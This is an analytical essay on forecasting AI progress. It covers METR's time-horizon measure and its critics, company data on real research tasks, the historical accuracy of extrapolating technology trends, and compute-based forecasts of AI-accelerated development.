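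Progress that looks like steady doubling when measured in hours can look like a sudden start when measured in dollars, because the weaker models produce nothing that people would pay for. We can't calculate a doubling time for a value that starts at zero. The dollar figures are very uncertain, however, because METR estimated the human costs from two interviews and an AI model's guesses.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

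In 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. How long people take to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, and they take longer if the alphabet is unfamiliar. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years. Marcus and Davis saw no sensible way to place songwriting at a single point on METR's chart.

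They also thought someone could assemble two reasonable sets of simple tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. Those times differ by a factor of 40, or more than five doublings. If this is right, GPT-4's measured horizon of 4 minutes reflects METR's choice of tasks as much as it reflects GPT-4's ability.

Marcus and Davis went too far in concluding that nobody can use the chart to make predictions. Within METR's own collection of tasks, the time humans took on a task predicted well whether AI models would succeed at it, and a crude measure can still follow a steady trend. But their objection shows that we need evidence from other collections before we assume that AI improves at the same rate on them.

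*WeirdML Time Horizons* provides a little evidence on this question. It calculates horizons from a separate set of machine learning problems, using models from June 2023 to February 2026, and finds that a single trend fits them well. The human times are for a typical AI researcher working without AI help, while METR's contractors could use AI on some of the tasks. According to the analysis, such differences should change the horizons more than the doubling time. However, the human times are estimates by language models, and nobody has checked them against real people.

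Marcus returned to the subject in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. He points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR has no results at 95% or 99%. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

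Requiring a higher success rate changes the measured growth rate only if success falls off with task length differently in newer models than in older ones. Newer models might, for example, improve mostly on long tasks while still making occasional mistakes on short ones. The 50% horizon would then grow quickly and the 99% horizon slowly, and a business that needs reliable work would see much less progress than METR's chart suggests.

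### Tidy tasks and a small group of testers

METR lists five ways its original tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, none of them involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. A single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment typically changes only when the AI system changes it. Lee adds that in real work, it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

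METR tried to measure this difference by scoring its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness." On the messier half of those tasks, no model in the 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues in Transformer that METR should have made this its main result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do. That result would have better described what AI could do then, but a low success rate in one year isn't evidence of slow growth.

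METR answers that performance improved at similar rates on the messier and the tidier tasks. But Second Thoughts points out that none of the tasks were very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Applying the growth rate to such work is therefore another extrapolation, to a kind of task METR hadn't tested. Second Thoughts compares this with manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows, but much faster for transistors than for wind turbines.

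Witkin objects to the human testers used for the longer tasks in METR's 2025 paper. Most of these tasks came from a collection called HCAST, and METR used 286 successful attempts at 97 of them, or about three per task. It found the testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin also thinks paying them by the hour gave them a reason to work slowly.

METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, but it reduced the incentive to work slowly by adding a bonus for success and a larger one for being the fastest. Suppose the hourly rate was $75 and people took four hours on average. The fastest person would then get an extra $300. Working an hour longer would earn someone $75, so it would raise their expected earnings only if it reduced their chance of winning the $300 by less than about 25 percentage points. Someone with no chance of being the fastest would still earn more by working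 slowly.

Longer times on every task would raise the horizons without changing the growth rate, so Witkin's point about leaked answers is potentially more serious. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the study and found that 11 included tasks with public solutions. In another ten, the tasks themselves were public. If newer models have memorized more of these solutions than older ones, METR's growth rate is too high, but Witkin doesn't show that memorization increased over time. METR has also changed many of its tasks since then, so the proportions may be different now.

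### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update includes some of the messier work that its earlier tests lacked. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

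The models have still improved. METR describes newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so a model can presumably pass the bar without producing useful designs. These labels show that the models improved, but not how fast, because we don't know how far apart the labels are or how much further a model must improve before its designs are useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

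Ability at this kind of work may also grow more slowly. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check success quickly. The value of a new research direction may not become clear for months, and experts may disagree about it even then. Infobae reports that METR, which found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, warned that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the real improvement.

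### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Companies can also measure how often AI succeeds at the work their employees give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports this for the company's research staff from January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

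OpenAI published an update with the same main title on 18 November, using a revised method. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These averages cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work they appear to have finished can need substantial correction.

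In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to estimate that a real task can be about 16 minutes long before agents' success rate falls below 80%. His estimate for Google, based on data released with its Gemini Argon model, is about 9 minutes. When he instead converts ECI scores into hours, the horizons are roughly 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

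Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data directly imply, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. His ratios, and the size of the gap, also depend on two other choices.

One is the use of horizons converted from ECI scores instead of measured ones. METR measured a 4-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 15 times the figure for OpenAI and 27 times the figure for Google. These ratios probably understate the gap for the newest models, because Mythos Preview is an older model from another company, but they don't depend on the rule of thumb about ECI points.

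Naam's comparison also assumes that an hour of human work means the same thing in both sets of data. An expert who already knows the field might be as much as ten times faster than METR's testers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long such an expert would take, this difference could account for a factor of ten, leaving a gap of about 3.3-fold instead of 33-fold. Even so, the OpenAI and Google figures are good evidence against the claim that a company's AI systems can reliably do a day's work on their own.

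### Is the gap constant or growing?

The size of the gap affects when AI will reach a given level at real work, but we can't infer from it how fast AI is improving. If the horizon on real tasks is always one thirty-third of the horizon on tests, both have the same doubling time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, the horizon on real tasks would be about 20 months behind the horizon on tests.

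If the gap is growing, real ability is improving more slowly. Suppose the test horizon doubles every four months and the real one every eight. The gap then grows from 33-fold to 93-fold in a year. Starting from Naam's figures in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach a 40-hour working week at these dates:

| Assumption | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon estimated from tests, doubling every 4 months | 9 months | mid-2027 |
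| Real tasks, doubling every 4 months | 29 months | early 2029 |
| Real tasks, doubling every 8 months | 58 months | mid-2031 |

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. His Google data cover only one period, so they can't show whether the gap there has changed. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would double only once between June and October, so the estimates would have to be accurate to well within a factor of two to show slower growth.

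A rough calculation with OpenAI's four published percentages shows how hard this is. We can take the middle of each range of task lengths, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fit the kind of logistic curve METR uses through the two points for each month. The curve is flatter in October than in March because success fell less in October as tasks got longer. If we treat that difference as noise, we can instead use one average slope for both months.

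| Calculation | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, same slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon hardly grew and the gap widened quickly, but with the same slope, the horizon on real tasks grew about as fast as METR's. Fithian found that one slope for all models usually gave better predictions on METR's tasks, but OpenAI's tasks may be different.

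The separate-slope estimate is also very fragile, because it uses results on tasks of two hours or more to estimate a horizon of minutes. If agents had succeeded at 31% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would double from 16 minutes to 32. Naam had monthly data and may have avoided this problem. The close match with his 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and the separate-slope estimate doesn't. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, for example, dividing the October success rates by 0.9 would raise the horizon to 26 minutes.

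The 50% horizon is easier to estimate because it is close to the length of the tasks that OpenAI reports on. It grew 2.6-fold or 4-fold in seven months, depending on the slope used. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give 3.8-fold growth over the same period. These figures are consistent with a constant gap or a slowly widening one.

Changes in the tasks could distort the growth rate in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise could be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Suppose they give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished models. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved at either.

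But OpenAI also found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks as the agents improved. If the tasks within each range of lengths have become harder, the success rates understate the agents' progress. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by giving every new model the same sample of real tasks.

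## How accurate have extrapolated trends been?

Better data on real tasks would show how fast AI has improved, but any forecast also assumes that the trend will continue. People who trust trends often cite computer chips, which improved at a fairly steady rate for half a century, but the official speed record for aircraft has stood since 1976. There are plenty of examples of both kinds, so single cases are weak evidence for either side. A fairer test is to apply the same forecasting rule to many technologies and count every miss.

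### Hindcasts for 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested extrapolation on cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and aluminium, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For many dates in each series, they fitted a curve to the costs up to that date and used it to predict later costs, which were already known.

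The test covered six forecasting rules. The two best known are a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

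This partly answers the complaint that the choice of curve makes extrapolation arbitrary. But none of the six rules has a ceiling or reaches infinity in a finite time, so we can't use the test to choose between an exponential, an S-curve and a hyperbola.

One of the rules that Nagy and colleagues tested combined Moore's law and Wright's law. It fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. They blamed overfitting. Ge and colleagues ran the same risk when they judged curves by their fit to 15 past AI models.

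Moore's law and Wright's law performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially. If total production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling (Wright's law) is the same forecast as a 20% fall every three years (Moore's law). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them therefore adds little evidence beyond what either rule provides alone.

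Nagy and colleagues also used their error estimates and data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is 4 times the bottom for 2020, 11 years ahead, and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030, 21 years ahead.

### How errors grow with distance

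Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such errors should grow. Nagy and colleagues had extended a line fitted through all the past costs. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead, and treat its logarithm, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is that year's random shock, with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model have a permanent effect, so if a shortage makes a product 10% more expensive this year, costs in every later year start from the higher level.

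To forecast τ years ahead, we average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiply by τ and add the result to the latest value. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and together they have a variance of τK². The estimated drift is also uncertain, with a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The variance of the forecast error is the sum of the two:

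K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With six yearly changes, the bracket is 1 + 1/6 = 1.17 for a forecast one year ahead and 5 + 25/6 = 9.17 for one five years ahead. The five-year forecast therefore has 7.9 times the variance and 2.8 times the typical error, which is the square root of the variance. The table gives typical errors as multiples of K.

| Years ahead | 2 yearly changes | 6 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes |
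|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

A short record adds little error to a forecast one year ahead but nearly doubles the error at ten years. In long-range forecasts, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the drift, because τ² grows much faster than τ.

These errors are in the logarithm of the price, so they multiply or divide the forecast. The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, and K was 0.15. If the trend is estimated from six yearly changes, the typical error ten years ahead is 5.2 × 0.15 = 0.78, or a factor of 2.2. The forecast price is 37% of today's, and the real price should be between 17% and 80% of today's roughly two times in three. The forecaster can be fairly confident that solar panels will get cheaper, but not about how much cheaper.

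Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 53 technologies, basing each forecast on only five yearly changes so that they could make as many forecasts as possible. Errors grew as forecasts extended further ahead, as the formula predicts, up to 20 years. But the typical error was about 1.4 times as large as expected. They attribute this to shocks that tended to persist, so that one year of unusually slow progress often followed another. When they allowed for this, the formula fit the results.

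They also tried longer records, and forecasts improved with every extension up to 16 yearly changes, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. Old data therefore remain useful for ordinary technologies. This favours starting METR's trend in 2019 rather than 2024, unless the forecaster has a specific reason to think the process has changed. The arrival of reasoning models is such a reason, though we can't tell from it how long the new rate will last.

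Forecasts that started from the latest value were more accurate on average than those that started from a fitted line, especially over short periods. This finding applies less well to AI because the measurements are less precise. Companies and governments record prices fairly accurately, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Fitting a line through several models averages out some of this error, which a forecast from the latest value alone would carry into every later year.

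### Should a forecast flatten the trend?

One way to guard against a trend that fades is to assume from the start that it will. A damped trend adds a little less progress each year. If this year's progress is b and each later year brings 90% of the progress of the year before, the total after τ years is

b × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^τ)

With this damping, the progress forecast for the next ten years equals 5.9 years of progress at today's rate, and the total can never exceed nine years' worth, however far ahead the forecast runs. For a time horizon that now doubles every four months, a damped forecast gives 2.7 doublings in the first year instead of 3. After three years it gives a total of 7.3 doublings instead of 9, so the forecast horizon is less than a third as long as it would be without damping.

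The case for damping comes from the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s. Competitors forecast large numbers of real series, mostly from business and economics, and damped trends have often beaten undamped ones. Damping makes sense for product sales, whose growth slows as the market fills up, but progress in technology may not slow for the same reason.

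If technological trends usually fade, undamped forecasts should be too optimistic on average. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few of their series were long enough to test this. Damping by 10% a year would therefore have made most of these forecasts too pessimistic.

Energy forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs. Forecasts from Wright's law did better than those from experts, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, reports that all the methods tended to predict slower falls in cost than occurred. *Clean technology cost projections*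 finds that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Damping would also have made recent AI forecasts less accurate, because growth in the time horizon sped up after 2024. It is still a sensible precaution for forecasts of ten years or more, because Farmer and Lafond found some slowing over such periods and an undamped exponential soon gives enormous numbers.

### Trends that lasted and trends that stopped

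The original form of Moore's law, about the number of transistors on a chip, has done well in tests. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a study that fitted it to processors from 1970 to 2014 and then forecast the next four years. All the later processors fell within the forecast's intervals. But forecasting four years from 44 years of data is a fairly easy test. According to the formula with m = 44, nearly all the error comes from new shocks and almost none from the estimated drift.

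Chips kept improving because engineers replaced each method as it reached its limits. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the exponential trend as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each innovation. It also notes that the chip industry used Moore's law to plan its research. Companies that expected their suppliers and rivals to keep to that schedule had a reason to do the same. The forecast therefore helped make itself true, which would not happen with a trend that nobody was trying to maintain.

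Solar power is the standard example of experts wrongly expecting a trend to flatten. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted in its yearly outlook that new solar installations were about to level off, while they kept growing. Farmer and Lafond cite one of the agency's scenarios, meant to be favourable to renewable energy, in which solar panels generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 7% in 2024, roughly twice its share three years earlier, and another doubling at that pace would bring it to about 14% by 2027.

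But extending the exponential trend also gave a poor forecast. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's 7% of electricity is less than 2% of energy, and the forecast will miss by a wide margin. They had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. The agency's forecasts were too low and the exponential was too high, so reporting only the agency's error makes extrapolation look much more accurate than it was.

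Birth rates are a similar case. The United Nations (UN) repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon start to fall more slowly, but they kept falling at the same pace. A forecaster who extended the line would have beaten the UN for years. The line can't continue forever, though, because an average of one child per woman that falls by 0.05 a year reaches zero in 20 years. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says that South Korea's decline may have ended last year, while those of Colombia and Chile continue. The UN was right that the decline must slow but wrong about when, which mattered more for most practical purposes.

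The air speed record is the clearest case of a trend that stopped. It rose from about 975 km/h in 1945 to about 3,330 km/h in 1965, doubling every 11 years. At that rate it would now be well over 100,000 km/h, more than twice the speed a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth's gravity. The actual record is about 3,530 km/h and dates from 1976. As with chips, engineers had replaced one technology with another, in this case propellers with jets, but no government or company wanted to pay for the next replacement, and nobody could have seen that from the previous twenty years of steady growth.

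### The population curve that reached infinity

The most famous failure of extrapolation came due on 13 November 2026. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population, N, in the journal *Science*:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The formula is almost exactly the simple hyperbola, and it reaches infinity late in 2026. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it to 24 population estimates covering some 2,000 years, and its typical error was only 7%. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population would be better at overcoming natural limits and would grow faster. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to make a point about population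 control.

The forecast looked accurate for three decades. Umpleby titled a 1987 follow-up "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. Both can be right because the equation gives about 5.6 billion for those years, so close to the real figure that which was larger depends on the population estimate used.

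| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8.0 billion |

The explanation behind the curve failed long before population totals departed from it. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* that population growth reached its highest rate ever in the early 1960s. Cohen says von Foerster's picture stopped being right at just that moment. Growth then slowed as women had fewer children.

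Population stayed above the formula's curve until the 1990s because it had started above it and was still growing quickly. Comparing growth rates instead of totals could have revealed the problem earlier, since the formula gave growth of about 41% between 1975 and 1990, while the real population grew by about 30%. So a forecast can be nearly right about the level for years after it has become wrong about the growth rate.

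Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They also calculated that Charlemagne, using the same equation and the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins describe how precisely the data determine the curve, assuming population follows it. They don't include the chance that people will start having fewer children.

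They also argued that they had to extend their evidence by only 4%, since the time from 1958 to 2026 is short compared with 2,000 years. But their formula has population doubling by about 1993, doubling again by about 2010, and growing without limit as 2026 approaches. A fairer measure of an extrapolation's length is how much the quantity has to grow. By this measure, many AI forecasts that cover only a few years extend the evidence a long way.

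### Which trends end up in the record

Famous trends make extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because long-lasting trends have the most time to become famous. Suppose 100 technologies are improving exponentially, and each has a 10% chance every year of stopping. After 30 years, about four are still improving, and those are the ones people write books about. Someone who looked only at those four would conclude that exponential trends last for decades. But a trend picked at random from the original 100 had only a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

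Spectacular failures also attract attention, which biases the record the other way. People remember the 1960 population forecast because it gave a date for the end of the world. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists plateaus that forecasters predicted too early, and a critic could compile an equally embarrassing list of failed forecasts of exponential growth.

Systematic tests reduce this bias but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole history. One was nuclear power, whose cost rose. Dropping them is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. The 13 may include some that got cheaper for five years and then stopped, and extrapolation would have failed for those.

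The remaining technologies are also an odd mix. The paper classes 39 of the 53 as chemicals, and many of those series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making chemicals from oil. Longer series also allow more forecasts, so American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 possible forecasts, or a third. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight made no important difference, and neither did removing half the technologies at random. The result therefore doesn't depend on milk, but these checks can't show what would have happened with technologies that nobody kept records of because they never got far.

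When someone picks a trend without hindsight, the errors are therefore probably larger than the formula suggests. AI forecasters face a version of the same problem, since METR's time horizon attracted attention partly because it had grown so fast and steadily.

### AI forecasts with known results

AI forecasting has a much shorter record. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Hindcasts, which test a forecasting method on past data, can fill part of the gap. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability score forward from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out. They chose that date because it was about the hardest for the method, and they report that the forecast would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year.

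The error can seem slight in points but large when scores are converted to time horizons. A rough version of the test starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 in June 2024 and adds 0.352 points a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for the period before April 2024. That gives 2.2 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. Under their conversion from scores to hours, the 0.44-point gap means a time horizon about five times as long. Their own forecast may have been more accurate, since including data from April to September 2024 would have raised its slope a little.

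The other AI forecasts that can now be checked were either too low or too high. METR's original seven-month trend was too low within a year, Ge and colleagues' S-curve was lower still, and the steepening curve behind *AI 2027* was too high. When extended from GPT-4, METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196.5 days gave only about a fifth of the horizon measured in February 2026. This comparison slightly understates the trend's error because METR included some of the later models when it calculated the rate.

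Expert judgement hasn't clearly been steadier than extrapolated trends. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. The two forecasts can't both have been accurate to within a few years, though we can't tell from the change which was closer to the truth.

We can use Farmer and Lafond's results to estimate how far off an AI forecast might be. In their data, technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in natural logarithms. A time horizon that doubles every 196.5 days improves at a rate of 1.29, so K would be about 1.0. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and uses six yearly changes, about as many as METR's record allows.

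| Years ahead | Forecast | Typical range | Same error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 hours | 20 to 170 hours | 10 months early or late |
| 3 | 760 hours | 90 to 6,300 hours | 20 months early or late |
| 10 | 3,100 working years | 18 to 540,000 working years | 4 years early or late |

The formula is a rough guide because it is based on costs rather than test results, and the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved at only about two-thirds of this rate. Even if the formula is right, about a third of forecasts should miss by more than the typical range, and persistent shocks would widen that range further. Still, the few errors measured so far are consistent with the formula. The forecast from GPT-4 missed by a factor of five over almost three years, and the formula's typical error at three years is a factor of eight.

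For forecasts one year ahead, the record supports extending the trend and expecting an error of about a factor of three. Few trends in these studies changed completely within a year, and assuming no growth would have produced a worse forecast in nearly every case. Estimates of how quickly AI's time horizon doubles range from four months to seven, but after one year the two rates differ by a factor of only about two and a half, which is within this margin of error.

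Extrapolating the trend three years ahead can still show that large further growth is more likely than not, but not whether AI systems will manage two-week tasks or three-year tasks. Plans that depend on the difference will require other evidence. Ho and colleagues' forecast of a 17-week horizon can be checked in October 2028 and will be one of the first serious tests of extrapolation this far ahead.

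For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula's margin of four years either way is too narrow, because it assumes that the same process continues with the usual shocks. Air speed and population departed from their trends because people stopped paying for faster aircraft and started having smaller families. Past data could not have shown when that would happen. METR's measure would also stop working well before the ten years were up. Nobody could time a person on a task that takes 3,100 working years, so the forecast would be impossible to check.

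## Does knowing the causes of progress give a better rate than the trend?

A forecaster who had tracked aircraft budgets and birth rates might have foreseen that air speed and population were about to depart from their past trends. AI forecasters who work from causes hope to foresee such changes too. They estimate how fast the inputs to AI research are growing, what could stop that growth, and how much progress each input brings.

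### Computing power, better methods and money

Training an AI model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, which forecasters call training compute. Researchers also keep finding methods that get the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying the two gives what forecasters call effective compute:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, the number of operations with old methods that one operation with current methods replaces. Because C and A multiply, their growth rates add when counted in doublings per year. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, and that the compute a language model needs for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. If we take fourfold and threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 2 + 1.6 = 3.6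 doublings.

When the time horizon was doubling every seven months, or 1.7 times a year, each doubling went with about two doublings of effective compute. This ratio also comes from past data, so a forecast that uses it will reproduce the old trend unless we expect an input to grow at a different rate from before.

There are good reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow. Companies have increased compute largely by spending more, and a $1 billion training run whose budget tripled every year would cost $243 billion after five years. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. Companies have already trained models on much of the good text on the internet, so they increasingly use generated text or problems that a program can check. Some of these limits would show up in construction plans and company budgets well before they affected test scores.

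### What happens if compute growth halves?

Suppose growth in training compute slowed from fourfold a year (two doublings) to twofold (one doubling). If algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year, growth in effective compute would slow from 3.6 doublings a year to 2.6, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to 9.7.

But better methods may also depend on compute, because researchers have to test their ideas on real models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, one of them a METR researcher (METR, 2025), assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. From this assumption and the steady growth of both compute and the time horizon from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would double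 the time the horizon takes to double.

The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and gives results for the old seven-month doubling time and a faster one of four months.

| Assumption | Doubling time, old trend | Horizon after two years | Doubling time, faster trend | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 7 months | 172 hours | 4 months | 1,024 hours |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms keep their pace | 9.7 months | 89 hours | 5.6 months | 320 hours |
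| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow equally | 14 months | 53 hours | 8 months | 128 hours |

Whitfill and his co-authors also applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute. In one case, they projected that AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

Their result depends on the strong assumption that AI systems won't improve AI fast enough to make up for slower growth in compute. The model also has no delay between spending and results, although a company could keep making progress for some time using ideas it had already tested. The result is a reasonable estimate if people still do most of the research. METR went to Anthropic to study whether AI has begun to change that.

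### The argument that the speed-up should fade

An explanation that circulated on LessWrong in early 2026 attributes the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning. Companies had used little compute for this kind of training before the first reasoning models, so they could increase it much faster than their total training compute. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute and grows 40-fold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share rises to 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on it can grow no faster than the total, so progress should slow, though the models keep their earlier gains.

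The arithmetic is sound, but the argument also requires that reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found the case for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, partly because companies were greatly increasing this training. He thought such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, and that large increases in reinforcement learning had brought no very large jumps.

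Much larger horizons arrived over the next six months, so he may have written too early. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. We'd expect a new method to produce a jump. The steeper trend may last only while reinforcement learning's share of compute keeps rising, or it may continue after that, and we can't tell which from public scores. Companies know how they divide their compute but rarely publish it.

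### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR saw such figures at one company, Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there. According to extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they received test scores for unreleased models, compute figures for different kinds of training, and records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

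The main public evidence is still the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models behind the finding, all of which finished training between July and October 2026. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in the fitted trend. Overall, METR's researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, both outside that interval.

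The speed-up is uncertain partly because growth between 2023 and 2025, which sets the old rate, may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 30% higher than its actual rate in those years, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, such as signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a hiring spree, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it lasted.

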